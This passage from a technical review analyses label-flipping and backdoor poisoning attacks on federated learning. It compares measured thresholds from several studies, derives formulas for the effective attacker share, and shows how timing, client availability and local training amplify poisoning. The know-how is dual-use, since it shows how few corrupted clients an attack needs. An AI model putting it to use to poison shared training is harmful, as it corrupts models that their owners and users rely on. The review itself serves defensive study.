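| Coat → shirt | 51.50% | 89.60% | 38.10 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.80% | 73.15% | 23.35 |

The average difference is 12.08 points for the three CIFAR-10 flips at the top and 24.46 points for the three Fashion-MNIST flips. These averages come from few runs, because at the default $m$ of 10%, a malicious client should appear in the last round 42% of the time, or in about four of the ten runs per flip.

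The same odds can be used to estimate roughly how much of the average damage comes from the last draw of clients. For CIFAR-10, 42% of 12.08 is about 5 points, and the average loss of recall at $m$ = 10% was about 6. For Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives 10 points, more than the average loss of 7, so the estimate is crude. Still, average recall at a small $m$ seems to mix nearly undamaged models with badly damaged ones, and few individual runs will be close to it. With one malicious client among 50, nine runs in ten have no malicious client in the last round.

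*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, a follow-up from the same group, found a similar asymmetry with different boundaries. The effect of poisoning in the first 120 of 200 rounds disappeared during later clean training, while poisoning in the last 60 lowered the final model's performance on the victim class. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose an earlier skill as they train on something else. It also shows that honest updates shrink as training converges while poisoned ones stay large, so the same number of malicious clients shifts the average more late in training.

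The two studies disagree about how quickly the damage fades. Tolpegin and colleagues report that recall returns to normal almost at once, whereas the follow-up reports that the damage lasts 30 to 50 rounds and that an attack usually needs several rounds to take effect. The results probably differ because malicious clients filled 60 to 90% of the places in the follow-up's poisoned rounds, which repeatedly reinforced the wrong labels. An isolated poisoned round gives the network less time to adjust its earlier layers.

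The advantage of late poisoning does not come only from chance in which clients are selected. Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a procedure in which every client trains in every round. A quarter of their 50 or 100 clients were malicious and shifted every MNIST label up by one digit in all ten rounds, the middle three or the last three. Attacks in the middle rounds had little effect on accuracy, while attacks in the last rounds or throughout had more. Attacking throughout did the most damage to logistic regression, and attacking at the end did the most damage to a convolutional network. These attacks changed all ten classes and training was very short, so the result supports the importance of timing but is weak evidence for how many clients a class-to-class attack needs.

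#### Being available more often

An attacker can also raise its share of the places in a round without controlling more clients. For example, if a server accepts only phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, the attacker can keep its phones plugged in while honest users carry theirs around. Tolpegin and colleagues modelled this with an availability parameter $\alpha$, the probability that a given place in a round goes to a malicious client. They tested values from 0.6 to 0.9, started poisoning at round 75, and averaged recall over the last 125 rounds and three runs.

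When $m$ was 10% or more, higher availability consistently lowered recall further, with losses above 20%. Below 10% it made little difference, because an attacker with one client ($m$ = 2%) or two ($m$ = 4%) can fill at most two of the five places in a round, however often those clients are available. At 10% the attacker has five clients, enough to fill every place. An $\alpha$ of 0.6 then produces a malicious majority in 68% of rounds, and an $\alpha$ of 0.9 does so in 99%, compared with 0.5% when the server picks at random.

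The 10% in these results is not comparable with the 10% in an ordinary experiment, because the attacker owns a tenth of the clients but supplies 60 to 90% of the updates. The ceiling is also specific to a server that picks five clients at a time. If the server picked 50 from a population of 500, an attacker would need 26 clients, or 5.2%, to be able to form a majority of those picked. In a population of 50,000, 26 clients would be 0.05%.

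### What several local steps change

Even with full participation, federated averaging matches training on the pooled data only if each client takes a single step per round. After the first step, each client continues from its own updated model instead of the shared one.

In an example with a single parameter, two clients have equal weight, and the honest client's loss is lowest at 1 while the malicious client's is lowest at 0. The malicious client holds nine tenths of the source-class examples, so its loss has a curvature of 0.9 and the honest client's has a curvature of 0.1. Curvature is how quickly the slope grows with distance from the minimum. With steps of size 1, a client with curvature $h$ covers a fraction $1-(1-h)^K$ of the distance to its own minimum in $K$ steps. The averaged model settles where the two clients' updates cancel.

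| Local steps per round | Distance covered by the malicious client | Distance covered by the honest client | Where the average settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 0.16 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65% | 0.39 |
| Until training is complete | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

One local step gives the same answer as pooling the data, 0.10, where the malicious client's larger dataset dominates. But the malicious client's model reaches its minimum almost immediately, so further steps benefit only the honest client. Long local training therefore makes the result depend less on the number of examples and more on the number of clients.

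Clients with more data also take more training steps. Clients usually train in small batches, so in one pass over its data a client with 4,000 examples takes eight times as many steps as a client with 500, and its update is about eight times as large as long as the steps are small. The server may then multiply that update by the client's larger weight, which counts the client's size twice. The table applies these idealised cases to the ten-client federation.

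| Local training | Server's weights | Effective share of clients 1 and 2 | Effective share of clients 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on all data | By number of examples | 70% | 10% |
| One step on all data | Equal | 25% | 25% |
| One pass in small batches | By number of examples | 94% | 2% |
| One pass in small batches | Equal | 70% | 10% |
| Until training is complete | By number of examples | 64% | 23% |
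| Until training is complete | Equal | 20% | 50% |

The same five small clients can account for 2% to 50% of the pull on the source class. These calculations ignore interactions between classes and assume that the clients' pulls add up, which is only approximately true in a deep network. But they show that the number of malicious clients means little unless we also know how the clients are weighted and how much local training they do.

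#### How large the difference can be

Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, derives the largest possible gap between the averaged model and the pooled one, for losses that are quadratic like those in the two-client example. Let all curvatures lie between $\mu$ and $L$. Let $\zeta$ be the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the pooled optimum, which is zero if they agree there. The gap is then at most

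$$\zeta\,\frac{L-\mu\chi}{2\mu L\sqrt{\chi}}$$

The number $\chi$ describes the amount of local training. It equals $L/\mu$ for a single step, which makes the gap zero, and falls towards 1 as the clients train to completion. In the two-client example, $\zeta$ is 0.09 and the formula gives 0.40 for complete local training, which equals the shift from 0.10 to 0.50. The gap grows in proportion to the disagreement between clients, and more local steps cannot raise it above a fixed limit.

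Other recent analyses agree on the direction. *Beyond Aggregation* (2025) bounds the lasting error by a quantity proportional to the clients' disagreement and to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the number of local steps, so four times as many steps double the bound. The bound is loose, because it stays above zero even for a single step. *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (2025) separates the error due to local steps, which vanishes when each client takes only one, from the error that arises when the server picks some clients more often than others, which is the kind the availability attack produces. *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (2025) uses the weighted average of the chosen clients' own optima as each round's reference point, and the last row of the two-client table ends up at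 that average.

According to *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (2025), the gap disappears when all clients have identical data distributions and losses. A label-flipping attack breaks this condition even if the images are IID, because honest and malicious clients label them differently. The tipping point still stays at 50% malicious clients in the simplest case, where clients are equally large and the only parameter is the margin between the source and target scores on clear source images. If half of the clients are malicious and the margin is zero, the two groups move it equally far in opposite directions at every step, so the average stays at zero however long they train. With fewer malicious clients, the source class wins. At $q$ = 10%, the source probability settles at 0.90 with one local step per round and at about 0.92 with 50 steps of size 0.1. The extra local steps make the model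 slightly more resistant here because a malicious client's updates shrink as its own copy learns the wrong label.

None of these results gives a number for a deep network. Wang's formula assumes full participation and does not cover the irregular losses of neural networks, and the one-parameter example shares only its labels with real data. The theory of Allouah and colleagues covers such losses, but only with robust aggregation. Under that theory, more local steps can reduce the lasting error that malicious clients cause if the step size is small enough. The extra steps average out the noise from picking training examples at random, but do not remove the error caused by differences between the honest clients' data.

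In experiments, uneven data has made label flipping more harmful. Eslami Abyane and colleagues compared IID with increasingly non-IID splits of CIFAR-10, giving every client the same number of examples. Each selected client made five passes over its data. The uneven split lowered accuracy by 5% when 10% of the clients had random labels, and by 13% when 50% did. On Fashion-MNIST, the drops were about 3% and 8%. Random relabelling differs from class-to-class flipping, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the local passes from that of the sampling. A class-to-class attack on non-IID data may still need fewer corrupted clients than the pooled calculation suggests, even when $q$ is known.

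## Measured thresholds for label flipping under federated averaging

The one-half rule predicts that recall falls slowly until nearly half of the source class is mislabeled, then collapses. Experiments with plain federated averaging only partly agree. In the best-known experiment, five of the six attacked classes lost half of their recall when between 24% and 43% of the clients were malicious. In a more recent one, flipping labels on half of the clients had no effect because those clients held only about a fifth of the source class.

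### From one malicious client to 25

Tolpegin and colleagues ran the standard experiment in 2020, with ten runs per setting and 50 clients holding equal IID shares of the data. In each round, five selected clients each made one pass over their data. The CIFAR-10 model had six convolutional layers and the Fashion-MNIST model had two. When trained with all the data in one place, these models reach accuracies of 79.9% and 91.75%, respectively.

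For each dataset they chose three flips, which matched a frequent mistake of the unpoisoned model, a rare one and one in between. The second column of the table gives the number of these mistakes per 1,000 test images. The other columns give the average loss of source-class recall, in percentage points, at each malicious fraction $m$.

| Flip | Mistakes without an attack | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
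|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

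With 30% of the clients malicious, dog recall fell by 49.5 points to 19.7%, so it was 69.2% before the attack. The loss of 69.2 points with 40% malicious therefore means that recall fell to zero.

Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Misclassifying every dog should by itself lower accuracy by 6.9 points, so the other nine classes must have gained about 30 points of recall in total. Most of that gain was probably in the cat class, because a model that labels every dog as a cat rarely misclassifies actual cats.

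The figures for $m$ = 10% show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the three CIFAR-10 attacks, source-class recall fell by about 6 points and target-class recall changed by 1.6 to 3.0 points. The other eight classes changed by at most 0.34 points in total, so the attack did little damage to classes other than the source and target. Tolpegin and colleagues describe the target-class change as a loss, but it was apparently a gain, because its sign in their figures is opposite to that of the source-class losses.

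These figures also show that the averages are noisy. For airplane → bird at $m$ = 10%, the loss is 6.3 points in the class-by-class figures and 10.2 in the sweep above. For coat → shirt, the losses are 10.0 and 16.0 points, respectively. These differences are hard to reconcile with the paper's quoted standard deviation of at most 1.45 points, but they are consistent with the effect of the last round. For coats, that effect alone gives single runs a standard deviation of about 19 points, so an average of ten runs can easily be off by 6 points.

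A loss of one or two points in a single row is therefore weak evidence of an effect. But at $m$ = 4%, all three CIFAR-10 attacks show losses of about 3 points, which would seldom happen by chance. On Fashion-MNIST, the evidence is about as strong at $m$ = 10%.

#### Which pairs are easiest to attack

Tolpegin and colleagues found that flipping labels between classes the model already confuses does not consistently do the most damage. Airplane → bird, the rarest mistake in CIFAR-10, reduced recall the most at four of the seven fractions of malicious nodes tested, while the more common dog → cat did so at only two. They conclude that an attacker may find it hard to identify the most vulnerable pair. *WeiDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in network intrusion detection, nevertheless flips the labels that its unpoisoned model confuses most often.

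However, comparing the drops in percentage points understates the effect of dog → cat, because dog recall started lower. At two of the four fractions where airplane → bird had the larger drop, dog recall had already reached zero. Airplane recall was 82.45% when the last round had no malicious client, which is a reasonable estimate of its starting value. As a share of starting recall, dog recall fell 37% at $m$ = 20% and airplane recall fell about 17%. At 30%, dog recall fell 72% and airplane recall about 59%. At 10% and below, the two relative drops are too close to separate.

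CIFAR-10 therefore fits the prediction that a class with more borderline images fails at a lower malicious fraction, but Fashion-MNIST does not. The model confused shirts with their target class more than twice as often as it confused coats with theirs, yet the attack harmed shirts less at every malicious fraction from 4% to 30%.

Interpolating between the measured fractions gives the approximate point at which each class lost half of its recall: 24% for dogs, 28% for airplanes, 37% for automobiles, 39% for shirts and 43% for coats. Trousers never quite lost half. Only dogs lost nearly all of their recall, at 40%, although airplanes came close. All of these figures come from IID data, so they apply equally to the malicious fraction and to the relabelled share $q$.

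### Ten clients and a pretrained model

Perifanis and Pavlidis (October 2026) separated the two quantities by using non-IID clients. They took a small version of MobileNetV4, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained all of it centrally on 40,000 sketches in ten classes until it classified 97.5% of test sketches correctly. Federated training then changed only the output layer, which has 12,810 parameters, or 1.3% of the network.

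Ten clients held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches each. All ten trained in each of 50 rounds, and the server weighted each client by its number of examples. Malicious clients relabelled every circle in their training data as a donut.

| Malicious clients | Their share of the server's weights | Relabelled circles | Relabelled share $q$ | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
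| 1 | 9.8% | 31 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 296 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 888 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,381 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

An ASR of 0.6% is three of the 500 test circles. That number did not change when five malicious clients held half of the total weight, but it rose to 63 when three malicious clients held a third. The experimenters chose the malicious clients at random for each setting, and the two groups have only one client in common. These results are the clearest evidence that a count of corrupted clients can be misleading, because only the smaller group had any effect.

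Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the relabelled share of the source class determines the ASR, and they explain this with the same pooled-data argument that gives the one-half rule. Their results are consistent with this, but the value of $q$ at which the switch happens can't be determined from them, because no setting has a $q$ between 21.4% and 64.3%. Each setting was also run only once.

With all ten clients malicious, the attack success rate passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7. With three malicious clients, it rose from 11.8% in round 40 to 12.6% in round 50. The test may understate the attack's success on new drawings, because the central training had already used 403 of the 500 test circles with their correct labels.

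### Swapping labels in pairs

The paper introducing the *AntiFLipper* defence also includes runs without any defence. Twenty clients trained ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, and 100 clients trained a much smaller network on MNIST for 200 rounds. By default, all clients took part in every round and made three passes over their data, and the server weighted them equally.

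The malicious clients swapped the labels of paired classes: 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. On CIFAR-10, this means airplane with automobile, bird with cat, deer with dog, frog with horse, and ship with truck. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all test images that the model assigns to the partner of the correct class. Every class is a source class, so overall accuracy is close to the average source-class recall. Overall accuracy therefore measures the damage directly, which it does not do in a one-way attack.

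The results below are for runs with 40% of the clients malicious. Each is an average over the last ten rounds and three random seeds, which reduces the effect of chance in the final round.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 44.2% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 42.1% | 36.4% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| MNIST, IID | 49.6% | 49.2% |

The MNIST figures are the most surprising, because most of the digits are easy to recognise and the one-half rule predicts few errors at 40%. Accuracy and ASR add up to almost 99%, so the model's predictions were nearly always within the right pair, but were the wrong digit about half of the time. The model may have scored the two digits about equally on individual images, or assigned both digits of a pair to the same class. The averages would be the same in either case.

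The CIFAR-10 runs also cover smaller attacks, on moderately non-IID data. Some had fewer malicious clients. In others, 40% of clients were malicious, but each relabelled only a half or a quarter of its examples, chosen at random again each round. The table orders the attacks by the approximate share of examples relabelled, which can vary because clients held between 1,244 and 4,835 examples.

| Relabelled share $q$ | Malicious clients | Labels each one flips | Accuracy | ASR |
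|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 10% | All | 74.3% | Not reported |
| About 10% | 40% | A quarter | 73.6% | 3.7% |
| About 20% | 40% | Half | 71.9% | 5.0% |
| About 30% | 30% | All | 61.0% | Not reported |
| About 40% | 40% | All | 44.2% | 32.8% |

The two ways of reaching 10% gave nearly the same accuracy, although one used four times as many clients. An attack success rate (ASR) of 3.7% is close to the background rate of about 3% that remained when the defence excluded every attacker. At 20% the effect is small but larger than the variation between seeds. Accuracy fell by 11 points between 20% and 30%, and by another 17 points between 30% and 40%.

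There is no attack success rate (ASR) for the run at 30%, but the run at 40% allows an estimate. At 40%, accuracy was about 30 points lower than under the weakest attacks and the ASR was about 30 points above its background rate, so almost all of the additional misclassified images went to the partner class. If the same was true at 30%, the ASR was about 16%.

The ASR was lower when data was distributed less evenly across clients. With 40% of clients malicious and each class concentrated on a few clients, the ASR was 18.7%. It rose to 21.4% when the server weighted clients by size, which gave large malicious clients more influence. Accuracy in these runs varied by about 9 points between seeds and was below 60% even without an attack, so the runs are weak evidence of where a threshold lies.

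### Results from outside image recognition

Network security would be a natural target for this attack, since an intruder gains a lot if a detector learns to treat hostile traffic as harmless, but the available experiments do not give a usable threshold.

In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, ten clients train a detector with federated averaging, and one of them flips between 1% and 25% of its labels. Accuracy rises and falls between neighbouring attack levels, but the flipped labels are at most 2.5% of the total, too few to plausibly explain these swings.

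The exact values on one of its two datasets suggest another cause. Accuracy was 96.80% without an attack, 96.80% with 3% flipped, and 3.20% with 10% flipped. The last two add up to 100%, as they would if the detector gave every record the same label and that label changed between runs. The average client loss without an attack was 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a two-class model that gives each class a probability of one half. The detector had probably learned very little even without an attack. The experimenters also drew the learning rate at random from a range whose largest value was about 100 times its smallest. The paper concludes that label flipping fails because the server can easily detect it, but these figures do not support a conclusion either way.

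*BRFID* (2026) includes an attack closer to the class-to-class kind, in which one client relabels attack traffic as benign. That client supplies 100 of the 300 decision trees in the shared detector. The experimenters send 60% of the examples of each attack type to one primary client and share out the rest, so a malicious client can relabel at least 60% of the examples of any type for which it is the primary client. The server collects trees instead of averaging parameters, so the experiment does not measure a threshold for federated averaging. But the uneven split is realistic for networks with different intruders, and it would let a single client pass the one-half mark for some attack types.

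An older experiment is a better test of the theory, although it used random flips. In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to distinguish four models of Raspberry Pi, a small computer, by how long they take to run a piece of code. The data belonged to five organisations, of which one, two or three replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their labels with random wrong ones. Under federated averaging, accuracy stayed above 90% when the malicious organisations changed up to half of their labels, but collapsed at 75%.

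This fits the calculation for random errors, in which the tipping point is 75% when there are three wrong labels. The calculation applies within a single organisation here because some device models were concentrated in a few organisations, so honest clients could not always outvote the errors. The experiment tested only four levels, so the actual tipping point could lie anywhere between 50% and 75%.

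### The studies compared by level of damage

The table lists the relabelled share at which each experiment reached the three levels of damage. The half-loss figures for Tolpegin and colleagues are interpolations.

| Experiment | First detectable effect | Half of the class lost | Near-total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | About 4% | 24% to 37% | 40% for dogs, not reached for the others |
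| Tolpegin and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | About 10% | 39% for shirts, 43% for coats, not reached for trousers | Not reached at 50% |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | Between 21.4% and 64.3% | Between 64.3% and 100% | Between 64.3% and 100% |
| *AntiFLipper*, CIFAR-10 | Between 10% and 20% | Not reached at 40% | Not reached at 40% |
| *AntiFLipper*, MNIST | No smaller attack reported | About 40% | Not reached at 40% |

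### Why the measurements depart from the one-half rule

Results depart from the one-half threshold in both directions. Tolpegin and colleagues found serious confusion with fewer than half the nodes corrupted, and *AntiFLipper* reports the same, while Perifanis and Pavlidis found little with 64.3% corrupted. Experiments have directly tested some of the possible reasons, but most are still inferences.

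#### The draw of clients

In the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, recall depends strongly on which clients are drawn in the last round, so some early damage is expected. The table lists the odds of drawing several malicious clients in a round alongside the average recall loss over the six attacks, as a share of approximate starting recall.

| Malicious fraction | Rounds with three or more malicious clients | Rounds with two or more | Average share of recall lost |
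|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 26% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% | 48% | 45% |
| 40% | 31% | 67% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 70% |

The measured losses are much larger than they would be if the last round alone decided the outcome and the attacker needed a majority in it, in which case the second and fourth columns would agree. They are closer to the third column, as if two malicious clients out of five were usually enough. The tipping point within a round would then be a relabelled share of about 40% or less. The fit is loose, and the individual attacks differ a lot.

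At $m$ = 40%, the damage from the dog → cat attack no longer depended on how many malicious clients were drawn in the last round. Average recall was zero, which means that all ten runs ended at or near zero, yet about a third of last rounds should have had at most one malicious client.

*AntiFLipper* tests the effect of client sampling more directly. With 40% of clients malicious, the ASR on non-IID CIFAR-10 was 32.8% when all clients took part and 30.6% when a random half took part in each round. Sampling did not make the attack stronger, but it raised the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds from 0.5 to 3.0 points. Serious confusion can therefore occur without sampling even when fewer than half of the clients are malicious, at least for this dataset and malicious fraction.

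#### Borderline images

A one-way attack should change predictions for ambiguous images first, which could explain why dogs were misclassified earlier than airplanes. This is an inference, because none of these experiments sorted test images by ambiguity. It also requires a great many ambiguous images. If cat is the only alternative, every dog image could be misclassified at $q$ = 40% only if none had a dog probability above 0.83 without the attack.

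Ambiguity can't explain the runs with swapped labels. Suppose that an image has honest probabilities $s$ for its own class and $t$ for the partner class, and that a share $q$ of both classes carries the swapped label. The difference between the two fitted probabilities is then

$$\big[(1-q)s+qt\big]-\big[(1-q)t+qs\big]=(1-2q)(s-t)$$

For any $q$ below one half, this has the same sign as $s-t$. A swap therefore brings the two classes closer together but doesn't change the prediction, even for a borderline image. A one-way flip isn't symmetric in this way, because it adds examples to the target class without removing any. The loss of accuracy at 30% and 40% must have some other cause.

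#### Memorised labels

A network that memorises wrong labels confuses the classes in proportion to $q$, which would also produce early damage. The runs with smaller attacks test this indirectly. If the accuracy without an attack is 74% and the background ASR is 3%, proportional confusion would give an accuracy of about 67% at $q$ = 10%, 60% at 20%, 53% at 30% and 46% at 40%. The measured values were about 74%, 72%, 61% and 44%. Only the last is close, so memorisation does not explain the whole curve.

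The run at 20% is weak evidence on this point because its attackers chose new examples to mislabel in every round, so the network had no fixed errors to memorise. In the run where 10% of clients flipped all their labels, the wrong labels stayed the same throughout, and accuracy still did not visibly drop.

Damage is more likely to grow in proportion to the number of malicious clients in a model that generates images than in one that classifies them. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) used federated averaging across 50 clients to train a generator that draws an image of the class named by a label. If malicious clients give the target label to all their source-class images, the generator should learn to draw a mixture of the two classes for that label. When the classes are equally common and a fraction $m$ of clients is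 malicious, the source class makes up $m/(1+m)$ of the mixture, which is 9% at $m$ = 10% and 23% at $m$ = 30%. There is no tipping point because the generator samples from all the images with a given label, whereas a classifier outputs only the most probable label.

Their measurements support this only roughly. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, to compare real source images with the images the generator produced for the target label. On a set of handwritten characters, the divergence fell from 221 to 193 at $m$ = 30%, so the generator's output had moved towards the source class. But at 10%, it did not fall on any of their three datasets.

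#### Thin margins

The remaining explanation for early confusion is that federated training disturbs the model by more than the margin the attack leaves. For a clear image, that margin shrinks from 2.20 at $q$ = 10% to 0.41 at 40%. Accuracy in the swapped-label runs falls fastest over the last part of this range, as expected if a disturbance of roughly constant size were reversing predictions.

Local training is a likely source of that disturbance, because Jebreel and colleagues found that a poisoned update changes the output weights of the two classes far more than an honest one does. Each client in the swapped-label runs made three passes over its data before the server averaged the models, which gave malicious clients plenty of time to train their own copies on the swapped labels.

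This account fits the evidence better than the others, but it is still an inference, because none of these experiments measured the margins or varied the number of local passes while keeping the relabelled share fixed.

#### Why 64.3% had so little effect

The weak result for circles and donuts needs a different explanation. Too few rounds can only partly explain it. The ASR was still rising after 50 rounds, but it had gained just 0.8 points in the last ten, and at that rate it would need about 470 more rounds to reach 50%. The pretrained starting point doesn't explain the result on its own either, since the same model misclassified most circles within seven rounds when every client was malicious.

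The choice of training sketches may matter more. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the clients drawings that were difficult for the pretrained model but tested on ordinary ones. When 64.3% of the difficult circles were relabelled, the output layer could learn to classify unusual circles as donuts and still recognise typical ones. When all of them were relabelled, no correctly labelled circles remained in the training data, and the model misclassified ordinary circles too.

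The effective share of the attack may also have been smaller than 64.3%. The three malicious clients held most of the circles but only 34.3% of the server's averaging weight. Every client trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps so that their size depends little on the size of the gradient. A client with few circles can therefore move the circle weights almost as far as a client with many, which brings the attackers' influence closer to their share of the averaging weight. Their effective share could have been between 34.3% and 64.3%, and if it was below one half, the low ASR would fit the rule. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not vary the starting model, the choice of sketches or the training method separately, so their experiment can't show which matters most.

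## How backdoor attacks compare under the same averaging

Five of the ten clients in the sketch experiment relabelled all their circles as donuts, but this had no effect because they held only a fifth of the circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis also had the same five clients plant a backdoor, and the finished model then classified 31% of the drawings carrying the trigger as donuts. A backdoor doesn't require attackers to hold a majority of any class, and the number of corrupted clients it needs depends on how easily the model can detect the trigger and how much of the malicious updates survives averaging and later honest training.

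### Why honest clients offer less resistance

Honest clients directly counteract a label flip because they give the correct label to the same kind of image. In a backdoor attack, the malicious clients relabel only images that carry a trigger, such as a white patch. Honest clients have no images with the patch, so nearly every patched image in the training data has the attacker's label, however few clients the attacker controls. A model that can detect the patch can fit all of this data by classifying patched airplanes as birds and other airplanes correctly.

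Honest clients still resist indirectly. A patched airplane looks mostly like an ordinary airplane, so their data gives it a high airplane score, and the patch has to overcome that lead. A simplified calculation shows what this takes. Let $M$ be the lead and $B_t$ the amount by which the patch has reduced it after $t$ rounds. Let $u$ be the amount that malicious training would add to $B$ in one round if every client were malicious, so that a malicious fraction $m$ adds $mu$. Honest training erases a fraction $r$ of $B$ in each round:

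$$B_{t+1}=(1-r)\,B_t+m\,u$$

$B$ settles at $mu/r$, so the backdoor eventually works only if

$$m>\frac{rM}{u}$$

If honest training never changes the weights that respond to the patch, $r$ is zero and the attack has no minimum number of clients, though it takes more rounds with fewer clients. With $M=4$ and $u=5$, for example, 10% of clients succeed in 8 rounds and 1% in 80. If honest training erases 5% of the effect per round, the threshold is 4% of clients. An attacker with 10% then succeeds after 10 rounds, while one with 1% never gets $B$ above 1.

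Real training is more complicated than the formula, partly because a malicious client's push weakens once its own copy of the model has learned the trigger. But the formula may explain why published thresholds for backdoors differ so widely, since $r$ and $u$ change with the trigger, the model and the honest data.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which $r$ is close to zero. The model predicts the next word in a sentence, and 94% of its parameters are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client updates only the embeddings of words in its own data, so if the trigger is a rare sentence, honest clients seldom change the parameters that the backdoor depends on.

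### Pixel patterns and natural features

Perifanis and Pavlidis use a trigger of 32 white pixels near the bottom-right corner of a 28-by-28-pixel drawing. A pixel pattern like this works with almost any dataset and can make the model classify an image of any class as the target class. But the attacker must add the pattern to each image they want misclassified, so they need access to those images after training as well as control of some clients during training.

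Natural triggers remove that requirement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call them semantic backdoors, and used three in CIFAR-10: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The model learns to classify these cars as birds in unedited photographs that anyone might take. An attacker who wants more control can choose a feature that rarely appears by chance, such as an unusual hat. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses black sunglasses, which an image-editing model adds to pictures of people to produce realistic training examples.

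A backdoor based on a natural feature is a label flip confined to a small part of a class, as in the earlier example where the attacker relabelled few airplanes but most of the seaplanes. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose inputs that were missing from the honest data. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and handwritten sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones.

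They then gave honest clients some of the same rare inputs with correct labels. The malicious clients held 100%, 50% or 10% of the rare examples, and in all five tasks the attack weakened as the honest share grew. It was still fairly strong at 50%. This roughly fits the one-half rule, since at 50% the rare inputs have as many wrong labels as correct ones.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues varied the number of writers whose digits a backdoor targeted. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each of whom was one client, and tried to make the model read sevens by selected writers as ones while still reading everyone else's sevens correctly. The attack became harder as the number of selected writers rose from 10 to 50. According to Sun and colleagues, this is because the model has to learn a more varied exception and honest clients hold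 more examples that correct it. If the attacker selected every writer, the task would be an ordinary label flip from seven to one.

### The same clients with both attacks

Perifanis and Pavlidis ran both attacks with the same clients, so their results are directly comparable. For the backdoor, each malicious client added the white pattern to 20% of its training drawings, chosen at random from every class except donut, and relabelled them as donuts. The table compares this backdoor with the label flip from circle to donut.

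| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled in the label flip | Label-flip ASR | Triggered share of all training data | Backdoor ASR | Accuracy with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60% | 0% | 0.42% | 97.64% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.60% | 2.0% | 0.73% | 97.64% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.60% | 6.8% | 21.87% | 97.34% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.60% | 10.0% | 31.27% | 97.10% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.80% | 20.0% | 54.71% | 96.84% |

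With one malicious client, neither attack had a clear effect. The backdoor's success rate was 0.31 percentage points above its background level, or 14 drawings out of 4,500 in a single run. With three malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded more often than the label flip, even though these clients held most of the circles. With five, the label flip had no effect and the backdoor's success rate rose. The label flip had the higher success rate only when all ten clients were malicious, because no correctly labelled circles remained.

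The backdoor's strength rises with the malicious clients' share of all training data. Each malicious client poisons a fifth of its drawings, so three clients with 34.3% of the data supply triggered examples equal to about 6.8% of the total. It hardly matters which of them holds the circles, since a drawing of almost any class can carry the trigger pattern. The number of malicious clients, adjusted for their size, therefore predicts backdoor strength much better than it predicts label-flip strength.

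The backdoor also reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The largest loss was 0.8 points, compared with 9.7 points for the label flip when every client was malicious. Accuracy in that backdoor run fell to 95.88% in round 10, then partly recovered as the output layer learned to separate drawings with the pattern from those without it.

#### What the two success rates count

The label flip's ASR covers 500 drawings and the backdoor's covers 4,500, because the label flip targets only circles and the backdoor is meant to work on every class. Perifanis and Pavlidis leave out donuts, the target class, because a model that classifies a triggered donut as a donut has made no mistake. The background rate is much higher when a study includes the target class. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report a 10% success rate for one failed pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10, and that 10% is just the share of test images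 that are birds.

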